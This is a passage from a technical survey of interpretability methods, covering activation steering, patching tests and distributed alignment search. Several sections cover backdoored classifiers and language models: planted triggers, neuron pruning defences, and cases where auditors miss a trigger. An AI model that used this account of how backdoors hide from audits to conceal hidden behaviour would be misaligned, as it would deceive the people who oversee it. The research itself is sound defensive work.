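Another option is to keep the clean inputs and change the intervention. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) searched for small changes to a network's neurons that would most increase its classification loss on clean images. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ each between −ε and ε, so ε = 0.4 allows changes of up to 40%. They used gradient ascent on the loss to choose δ and ξ for all neurons together.

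With the same budget, two backdoored image classifiers made more errors than an ordinary one. They assigned most of the images they got wrong to the planted class, although none contained the trigger. The ordinary classifier's errors were also concentrated in one class, but much less strongly.

A small change can push an inactive neuron over its threshold. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1.0 from its weighted inputs and −1.2 from its bias, so the sum is −0.2 and the neuron outputs 0. With a budget of 0.4, the weighted inputs can rise to 1.4 and the bias can shrink to −0.72, which gives an output of 0.68. But if both terms are negative, no budget below 1 can activate the neuron unless changes to earlier neurons alter its inputs. The search also has to start from random perturbations, because a completely inactive neuron has a gradient of zero and gradient ascent alone would leave it inactive.

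Wu and Wang used this sensitivity to decide which neurons to prune. They gave each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights w, and looked for the masks that minimize

α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b).

Here b stands for the biases, L is the loss on clean images, and the maximum is over all perturbations within the budget. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favors masks that leave the network hard to disrupt. They set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, and pruned every neuron whose final mask value was below 0.2. In networks that rescale each neuron's output after the weights, they applied the perturbations and masks to the rescaling step, because rescaling would cancel changes made before it.

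Tests of adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) used an 18-layer image classifier with 4,810 neurons, six backdoors with different kinds of trigger, and only 500 clean images.

| Defense | Attack success rate, average | Change in clean accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a high learning rate | 3.0% | −7.0 |
| ANP | 1.2% | −1.5 |

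ANP prunes neurons in every layer and fine-pruning only in the last convolutional layer, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the perturbations were responsible. A better control is the same search with α set to 1, which removes the perturbations. In that search, no mask came close to 0. When Wu and Wang still pruned the neurons with the lowest masks, the backdoor disappeared once about 5% of neurons were pruned, as it did with ANP, but clean accuracy fell sharply with further pruning. The search without perturbations therefore ranked the backdoor's neurons low, along with neurons that the network needed.

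A stronger search did not always find the backdoor more reliably. Wu and Wang varied the budget and the number of gradient steps used to update the perturbations for one of the six backdoors.

| Budget ε | Gradient steps | Neurons pruned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

More steps helped when the perturbation budget was small, because a single small step was too weak to expose the backdoor. When the budget was large, more steps made the result worse, even though the method pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang explain that large, well-chosen perturbations make many neurons sensitive, so the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. They also suspect that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, since ordinary networks have sensitive neurons too. A large effect under the allowed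 perturbations is therefore a reason to suspect a neuron, but it doesn't prove that the trigger uses it.

### Ordinary ablation with triggered examples

With triggered examples, ordinary ablation can find a backdoor. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates how much each component contributes to a single prediction. For an image classifier with 2,306 filters, the method works as follows:

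1. Ablate a random 10% of the filters by setting their weights to zero, and record the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class.
2. Repeat this 50,000 times with different random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which filters were left intact. Each filter's coefficient is its estimated contribution to that prediction.

Because each filter is ablated along with many others, its coefficient averages its effect over many states of the network. The regression's predictions for new random ablations had a correlation of about 0.75 with the actual effects, compared with 0.52 for predictions made by summing the effects of ablating each filter alone.

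To locate a backdoor, Shah and colleagues used ten images, each with and without the trigger. They compared every filter's average contribution in the two groups, divided the difference by its standard error, and ablated the 25 filters that most harmed predictions on triggered images relative to clean ones. Accuracy on triggered test images rose from 37% to 84%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 88%.

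COAR uses ordinary zero ablations, and its scores are averages. Ablation on clean images fails, but COAR succeeds because half of the images contain the trigger and the test compares them with the half that don't.

The same approach works in larger language models. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained masks on prompts with and without a trigger to find a small group of neurons whose removal would restore normal answers. In a backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that refused every triggered request, removing 0.42% of the neurons lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on a dataset they had not used to find the neurons. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. The results were weaker for a backdoor triggered by a poetic style, where removing the neurons found left an attack success rate of 30.1% on new data.

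A low attack success rate is not sufficient evidence, because an ablation can produce one by breaking the model. This happened when Yu and colleagues left out a step that keeps the masks at exactly 0 or 1 during training. The attack success rate and the model's score on a mathematics test were both 0%.

### Backdoors that use ordinary components

Some backdoors in language models do not rely on dormant components. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, added harmless triggers during the models' original training. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved by patching between prompts with a real trigger and prompts with a fake one, and separately looked for the heads that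 carry the language of ordinary text.

In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the ten most important heads for a trigger and the ten most important for the corresponding language shared three to six heads, where chance would produce almost no overlap. Clean French or German text therefore uses some of the heads that the triggers depend on, and pruning silent heads would leave these in place. Removing them can also damage the model's normal use of the language. Ablating the shared heads made German text harder to predict, with or without the trigger. The same ablation made no significant difference to French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in the training data. Self-repair could also explain this result.

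*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position, but restoring any one of them brought back no more than about 3% of the effect. The MLP in the last layer accounted for about 62%. In the layers between, classifiers trained to recognize French in the residual stream mostly labeled the text as English, so an auditor searching there for signs of French would have missed the trigger. But corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French.

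Other backdoors seem more concentrated. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that ablating individual attention heads in critical layers lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. The models and triggers differ, but it may also matter whether a test ablates components or restores them. If several heads form an AND gate, ablating one has a much larger effect than restoring one. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early study, instead identified MLPs as the most important components.

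Lasnier and colleagues found shared heads, whereas Yu and colleagues could remove their backdoors with little loss of other abilities. These findings are compatible, because Yu and colleagues added their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models, while Gaperon had its triggers from the start. A head can also contain separate parts, so two behaviors that share a head may use different neurons. The mask training in *SafeSeek* also penalized overlap between the backdoor's neurons and the rest, so it would tend to find a separate set if one existed.

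### Working without the trigger

Many recent backdoor defenses for language models still assume that the defender knows the trigger. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors by changing a model's weights, but assumes that the defender can add the trigger to any prompt and observe the result.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger must partly guess which measure to use, because the measure that works best depends on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of pruning the least informative attention heads while checking accuracy on clean data. Pruning by gradients worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, but methods based on reinforcement learning and on Bayesian uncertainty did better when it was a writing style.

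ANP is also hard to transfer to language models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) argues that pruning methods designed for classifiers suit tasks with a fixed list of labels, whereas a backdoor in a language model can redirect an entire generated text. Wu and Wang could see perturbed images drifting toward one class out of ten, but a language model's possible responses can't be listed so briefly. The budget doesn't transfer either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used a budget of 0.012, about a thirtieth of the original 0.4, when it ran ANP for comparison on models that take both images and text.

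Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained SAEs on the Gaperon models to test the roles of inputs and interventions more directly. They scored each SAE feature by how reliably it was active on triggered prompts and inactive on others, then tested whether it controlled the model's language. One attention feature in the 8-billion-parameter model separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but ablating it had no effect on the switch to French. Ablating a group of residual-stream features at the same layer lowered the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Finding the components that control the switch therefore requires interventions as well as triggered inputs, because a component can respond to the trigger without affecting the output.

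The share of the SAE's training examples that contained a trigger also mattered. Raising it from the usual level of about 0.02% to 1% increased the largest reduction that ablation achieved at that layer from 38 to 79 percentage points for French, and from 2 to 92 for German. An SAE learns features by minimizing an average error, and a feature for something that almost never appears in the training data would lower that error very little.

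To imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with no triggers. On clean prompts, adding one of the resulting features to the residual stream made the model continue in French 91% of the time, and adding another made it continue in German 93% of the time. The model can already write French and German, so these may be ordinary language features, though an auditor who saw the effects of such strong interventions might take them for signs of a backdoor.

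Ablation on triggered prompts gave better evidence. At a later layer, ablating features found by the trigger-free SAEs lowered the switching rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. Features learned from clean text therefore carried part of the trigger's effect, but only a test with the trigger present could show this.

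## Steering a feature beyond its natural range

Antoun and colleagues steered a Gaperon model by adding a feature to its residual stream, and the model began writing French. If r is the residual stream vector at some token and d is the feature's direction, steering replaces r with r + αd. The researcher chooses the strength α, which can fall outside the range of values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. Steering therefore tests what effects a feature can have. To test the effects it normally has, researchers can patch in values it took on real inputs.

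A single threshold can make the two tests disagree. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 30 on ordinary inputs, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which the feature exceeds 50, or zero if it doesn't. Steering the feature to 120 makes the neuron output 70, and if that output promotes "I don't know", the model stops answering. The effect is real, but it never occurs through this neuron without steering, because the neuron outputs zero on every ordinary input.

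### Localization and editing

An early sign of this problem came from attempts to edit facts. Causal tracing is the noise-and-restore experiment that Li and Janson adapted. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, that layer seems to store the fact and so seems the natural place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. At each of nine layers, they used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix, to replace each fact with a false one. They scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

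The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding each fact's tracing effect at that layer raised the figure to 94.8%. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, success was slightly lower for facts with a larger tracing effect (correlation −0.13).

This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most closely related to editing scores when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a corrupted subject, which is the goal most like causal tracing.

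Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. In their view, causal tracing still shows where a model carries a fact, but the best place to change the model's answer may be somewhere else.

A successful edit also doesn't reliably show where a behavior is located in a model. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from a steering method that makes the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more truthful by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose outputs best let a simple classifier separate true answers from false ones. With the method's usual steering vectors, changing these heads worked far better than changing random sets of 16, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

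Wang and Veitch then trained the most effective edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets now often did as well as the chosen one, and about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked as well on their own, and the classifier did not do well on any of the five. The success of an edit was therefore no reason to think that the edited heads were special, although this is one behavior in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

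### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, set out tests that keep a feature at values observed on real inputs. They distinguish four claims that researchers often run together:

- Association: the feature differs between inputs that show a behavior and inputs that do not.
- Control: changing the feature changes the behavior.
- Sufficiency: the feature's natural values are enough to produce the behavior.
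- Use: the model's own behavior depends on the feature.

The tests for sufficiency and use need pairs of matched inputs. The target input c₁ is one where the behavior is expected to be stronger than on the comparison input c₀, and the feature's natural values on them are Z₁ and Z₀. Write Y(c, z) for the behavior on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited inputs:

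Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input. Removal copies the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express both as shares of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

These are denoising and noising, applied to a single feature. Downstream rescue, the third test, begins with an edit at an earlier point in the network that changes both the feature and the behavior on the target input. The researcher leaves that edit in place and restores the feature's natural value further on. If Y(U) is the behavior under the upstream edit alone and Y(U+R) is the behavior after restoration, then

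rescue = E[Y(U+R) − Y(U)] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U)].

A score of 1 on installation means the feature's value fully reproduces the target's average behavior. Che and Li take this score as the strength of sufficiency and the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use. They take the larger because removal can miss a feature that has backups, and rescue can miss one that works only together with others.

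Che and Li illustrate the arithmetic with an experiment on abstention, in which the model gives no substantive answer to a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" The feature is a direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, computed as the difference between the model's average activations for entities it knows and for entities it does not. They edited the feature at the last token of the entity's name, on 400 pairs of questions.

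| Run | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Known entity | 120 |
| Known entity, unknown entity's value installed | 280 |
| Unknown entity | 299 |
| Unknown entity, known entity's value put in (removal) | 287 |
| Unknown entity, upstream edit | 249 |
| Unknown entity, upstream edit, direction restored | 262 |

The natural contrast is 299 − 120 = 179 abstentions. Installation adds 160 abstentions, or 0.89 of the contrast, while removal eliminates only 12, or 0.07 of it. The upstream edit eliminates 50 abstentions and restoration brings back 13, so rescue is 13/50 = 0.26. At this token, the direction's natural value is almost enough to produce the full contrast, but the model depends on it very little.

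### A feature for unknown entities

Their main subject was a pair of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that earlier researchers had published as signals for known and unknown entities. Steering with the unknown-entity feature is very effective. On 400 questions about entities that the model does not know, it raised abstention from 33% to 79%, an increase of 46 points with a 95% interval from 40.5 to 51.5. (With the original rule, which looks for set phrases, the same steered responses would have scored 92%.)

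The steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector it was added to. Che and Li tested whether the effect required such a large vector by setting the feature to a chosen value at the last token of the entity's name in 400 new questions.

| Feature's value at that token | Abstention | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited: median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 37.0% | – |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
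| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The interval for the middle row runs from −1.2 to 4.2, so the data are compatible with no effect. The highest value is nearly four times the highest the feature reached without editing, and it raised abstention 10.5 points more than the natural value did (interval 6.4 to 14.6). Excess strength explains only part of the original result, because the same value raised abstention by 12 points here and by 46 under the published method. That method also adds the vector at every later token of the prompt, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

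Exchanging natural values between 148 matched pairs of questions also had little effect. Installing the unknown-entity feature transferred 0.12 of the natural contrast, and removing it eliminated 0.07. For the known-entity feature, installation transferred 0.05 and removal eliminated 0.20. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero, but the sample was small. The interval for the 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the unknown-entity feature might carry as much as a third of the contrast. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either feature, so the model may use them more than the removal scores suggest.

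The evidence against the known-entity feature is stronger on a second task, which compares two names for the same thing. For example, Gemma answers questions about the game "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately than questions about "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream vector from the common name's last token into the prompt with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points, so the information was present at that token. Copying only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6), so this feature did not carry that information.

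To check that their test could detect large effects, Che and Li also tried a direction that separates prompts telling the model to refuse from prompts telling it to answer. Setting this direction to its average value for refusals, at one token, raised refusal by 29 points, so edits within the natural range can have large effects.

### When natural values carry a behavior

The clearest positive case involves SAE features that help Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, choose between "is" and "are". An earlier study had labeled these features. Che and Li treated 147 of them, spread over six layers, as a single feature set and tested it on 232 pairs of phrases, such as "The nurse" and "The nurses", using nouns that had not been used in the labeling.

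| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Llama, known–unknown direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma, known–unknown direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, unknown-entity feature | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Gemma, known-entity feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

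Random sets with the same number of features and similar firing rates shifted the verb preference by 0.28 to 0.65 logits, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The first row can't be compared fairly with the last two, because it covers 147 features in a very small model working on a simple grammar rule, while the last two cover one feature at one token in a model about thirty times larger.

The first two rows use the same features and target values but differ in how they edit the model. The decoder update adds each feature's direction to the residual stream in proportion to the requested change. Because features overlap, applying an SAE to the edited stream gives values slightly different from the targets. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the stream that makes the SAE's values match the targets almost exactly. It comes much closer to the targets than the decoder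 update does, but reproduces the behavior less well. Che and Li attribute this to later layers taking the residual stream itself as input, not the SAE's values.

Llama and Gemma show opposite patterns. In Gemma, removing the known–unknown direction eliminates 0.61 of the contrast, but installing it transfers only 0.27, as expected of an input to an AND gate. Llama's direction looks more like an input to an OR gate, but this doesn't fully explain the results. If the direction were enough by itself, restoring it after the upstream edit should have brought back most of the lost abstentions, but it brought back only about a quarter. The upstream edit probably also changes something that the direction cannot make up for.

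### The case for steering

Researchers who steer features usually know that their interventions are unnatural, but some have good reasons to use them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) explain that they steered features to establish that they have the causal effects their labels suggest. Steering is well suited to that purpose. If amplifying a feature that seems to represent a bridge made the model talk about cooking, there would be reason to doubt the label.

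Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) defend steering more directly in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays. They argue that ablation makes features look less important than they are, for two reasons. An SAE often splits one concept among several features, so ablating one leaves the others. The model also attends to the same information at several tokens, and can derive the behavior again at a token the ablation did not touch. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior they had tied to it. Steering adds a signal, so redundancy elsewhere cannot cancel it.

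Results on the refusal direction independently support this argument. Che and Li found that ablating it at one layer and token reduced refusal by 6 points, compared with 45 points when they ablated it at every layer and token. Self-repair by later layers could hide some of a feature's contribution in the same way.

The preliminary check is less persuasive. If Danilov and colleagues knew that a feature was tied to a behavior because steering had produced it, then ablation would also fail if steering had exaggerated the feature's role. Installation can help tell the explanations apart because, like steering, it adds a signal that backups cannot cancel, but it does so at a natural value. Llama's direction passes that test despite its removal score of 0.07, but Gemma's unknown-entity feature does not. That feature may hold only a share of a concept that the SAE has split, but splitting probably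 does not fully explain the failure, since the complete known–unknown direction at the same token transfers only 0.27.

Danilov and colleagues steered each feature in both directions, at twice its peak activation, and compared the effects with the contexts in which the feature is normally active. Strengthening one feature makes text more literary, while weakening it makes the model describe a character in an assistant's voice instead of speaking as the character. The feature is active in 4% of ordinary assistant conversations, in 45% to 100% of conversations with each of four personas, and in every story. Agreement between the steering effect and the feature's natural activity is better evidence than either alone, but it does not show how much the model depends on the feature.

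They also steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers. Depending on the layer, between 40% and 72% of these directions produced an effect consistent enough to pass the filter used for real features. Most of the effects differed between kinds of prompt, and none brought out the assistant's character. A consistent change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a direction means anything, and a specific, predicted change is much stronger evidence.

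### Suppression and targeting

The same distinction appears in attempts to replace one answer with another. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) used prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2-2B completes with "Austin". They grouped the features active on each prompt by the concept each seemed to represent. To turn Austin into Sacramento, they suppressed the features labeled Dallas, Texas and Austin and amplified the features for a prompt about California. As a control, they repeated each swap with the same number of random features in each layer, excluding any with a relevant label.

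| Subject | Old answer gone, labeled features | Old answer gone, random features | Chosen answer appears, labeled | Chosen answer appears, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 93% | 83% | 31% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64% | 88% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Founders of companies | 64% | 87% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 38% | 74% | 4.4% | 0% |

Random features removed the old answer in 74% to 88% of runs, more often than the labeled features did on three of the four subjects, but they almost never produced the chosen answer. Birardi and Paulo attribute the difference to coverage and specificity. In their account, disturbing enough of the network will remove an answer, but producing a particular one requires amplifying features that encode it. They attribute the loss of the old answer to the ablated features. However, the random runs also amplified other features twentyfold, and that alone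 might have disrupted the output.

Steering at a fixed strength understates what the labeled features can do. When Birardi and Paulo searched for the best strength and the best combination of concepts for each swap, the chosen answer appeared in 73% of swaps for capitals, 78% for authors, 42% for founders and 19% for painters. With random features, a search over strengths produced the chosen answer in at most 8% of swaps on any subject. Picking features with a large estimated influence on the output was not enough either, since sets chosen that way, with the same total influence as the labeled sets, produced the right capital in 4% of swaps.

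These results affect how to interpret steering experiments that make a model abstain or refuse. Abstention may be closer to suppression than to targeting, because a model that can no longer identify an entity is likely to say it doesn't know. Damage would be a less plausible explanation if steering made the model name a particular wrong director.

### What steering changes inside the model

An edit can produce the chosen answer and still bypass the computation that normally leads to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which an edit that bypasses the computation has different consequences from one that doesn't. They fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves.

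The researchers then changed the model's internal representation of that bit at one token but left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited value, it should apply the next move to the edited state, even though the text still shows the original. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a state to work on rather than just pushing it toward a fixed answer.

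Ordinary steering vectors behaved differently. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors, which researchers build by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For translation into Spanish, a correct prompt pairs "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", gives more examples, and ends with a new word. A shuffled prompt has the same words with the pairs mixed up. Shih and colleagues measured how much of the correct behavior each intervention restored on 64 shuffled prompts. A score of 1 means it restored as much as patching in the correct prompt's activations at the last token, in the chosen layer and all later ones.

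| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so it works without recreating the activation that the model would have had on a correct prompt. The first row shows that even the genuine activation does almost nothing at that layer, possibly because later layers reread the shuffled examples. This limits what else we can conclude, since the model may well hold the task in a natural form at other tokens or across several layers, a possibility that Shih and colleagues leave open.

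The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where none of four vectors of the same size in other directions scored above 0.09. In Qwen, three other vectors built from task data scored 0.61 to 0.67, better than the function vector, although a random one scored only 0.18. The function vector's success in Qwen is therefore poor evidence that its particular direction represents "past tense".

Other work has begun to trace how steering vectors take effect inside a model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that different methods of steering refusal act through a shared circuit, and partly by changing the content that attention heads copy. Steering can also change where heads attend. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that this is a side effect of steering the query vectors that direct a head's attention, and that it underlies the accompanying loss of general ability.

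Patching with observed values reduces the risk of an unnatural route but does not remove it. Grant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that values that are natural individually can combine into an unnatural state. If two features always rise and fall together, patching only one creates a combination that no input produces. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway the model does not otherwise use. The same objection applies to Che and Li's tests. They had to add about 3.5 units of the unknown-entity feature's direction to raise the SAE's reading of that feature by 1, and the resulting residual stream may not match any real one.

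Measuring how far an edited activation lies from natural ones does not settle which case applies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", Liu and Chen tested how well the distance to the nearest natural activation detected these interventions. A score of 1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. The average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others did.

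In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, which have no planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their usual range. Their check is much less reliable when every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual, so the true share of interventions that relied on unusual activity could be higher.

### Control, sufficiency and use

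Each intervention supports a different claim and has its own way of going wrong.

| Intervention | Question it can answer | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beyond the natural range | Can someone control the behavior through this feature? | The effect may run through a pathway that the model does not normally use |
| Installing a natural value | Is the feature's natural value sufficient? | One feature may hold only a share of the information |
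| Removing a natural value | Does the model use the feature at this layer and token? | Backups can hide its contribution |
| Downstream rescue | Does an earlier change act through the feature? | The upstream edit may also do damage that the feature cannot repair |

Control through steering matters to an engineer who plans to steer a deployed model, but it matters less to someone asking what users could make the model do, because users can only type prompts. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) searched for prompts that would exactly reproduce steered activations, and their paper, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, presents evidence that none exist. A prompt might still come close enough to cause the same behavior.

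A feature's natural values can be rare. In the 0.2a + 20b model, suppose two inputs differ only in b, which is 1 on the target and 0 on the comparison. The natural contrast is 20, and installation and removal both score 1, although b's average importance under zero ablation is only 0.002. Steering b from 0 to 10 would change the output by 200, ten times the natural contrast. Installation and removal avoid both understating the effect of a rare feature, as average importance does, and exaggerating it, as steering does. However, they require the researcher to find an input on which b is active, and only one in 10,000 qualifies.

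## Directions optimized for the largest effect

Installing a natural value tests a direction that the researcher has already chosen. Researchers often choose the direction by training it to change the output, so they are searching for maximal influence. This search can find a direction that the network does not use, even when every copied value comes from a real input and none has the excessive strength that makes some steering results misleading.

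### Distributed alignment search

The best-known method of this kind is distributed alignment search (DAS). Suppose a researcher suspects that GPT-2 small represents, somewhere in the network, whether the repeated name in an IOI sentence came first or second. Let h_b be the state (the vector of activations at that place) on a base input, and h_s the state on a source input with the names in the other order. If d is a direction of length 1, patching along d replaces h_b with

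h_b + (d · h_s − d · h_b) d.

The new state has the source's value along d and the base's values in all directions at right angles to d. DAS finds d in four steps:

1. Start from a random direction and patch along it on many pairs of inputs.
2. Compare each output with the answer the model should give if the name order came from the source and everything else from the base. The usual loss is the cross-entropy of that answer.
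3. Adjust d by gradient descent to lower the loss, leaving the model's weights unchanged.
4. Test d on new pairs. The share of pairs with the expected answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

DAS can also learn several directions at once, with some assigned to each variable. Unlike patching neurons, it can find information spread across many neurons. However, the loss depends only on the output, so DAS can learn a direction d that the network does not ordinarily use.

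### A disconnected neuron and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a network of three hidden neurons. On an input x, their values (h₁, h₂, h₃) are (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only neuron 3 carries the signal to the output. Neuron 1 also varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Neuron 2 is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but any other value would change the output.

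Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | State after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 combined, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does nothing, but patching along their combined direction works as well as patching neuron 3. The two inputs differ along the combined direction because they differ in neuron 1. Copying the source's value along that direction adds 2 to both neurons. The change to neuron 1 has no effect, but the change to neuron 2 raises the output by 4, even though no input to this network gives neuron 2 a value of 2.

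### An MLP layer that the IOI circuit does not need

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-Inhibition heads, which send the signal about name order, and the Name Movers, which receive it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. It has 3,072 neurons, but its output matrix writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the output.

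They used DAS to find one direction among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, then tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. In the table, a decrease of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and a larger decrease means it prefers the wrong one.

| What was patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers flipped |
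|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but patching one direction inside the MLP removes almost half of its preference for that answer. Most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual direction keeps most of its effect in the same test, where the connected part is the part that the three Name Movers can read. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention, and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the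 residual direction faithful and the MLP direction an illusion.

The MLP might instead contain two real signals about name order that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is possible because the layer's input already contains the name order, so some disconnected pattern of neuron activity will differ between the two orders. The output matrix can write almost any vector, so another pattern can send the signal onward. The researchers expect to find a similar combination of patterns in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components.

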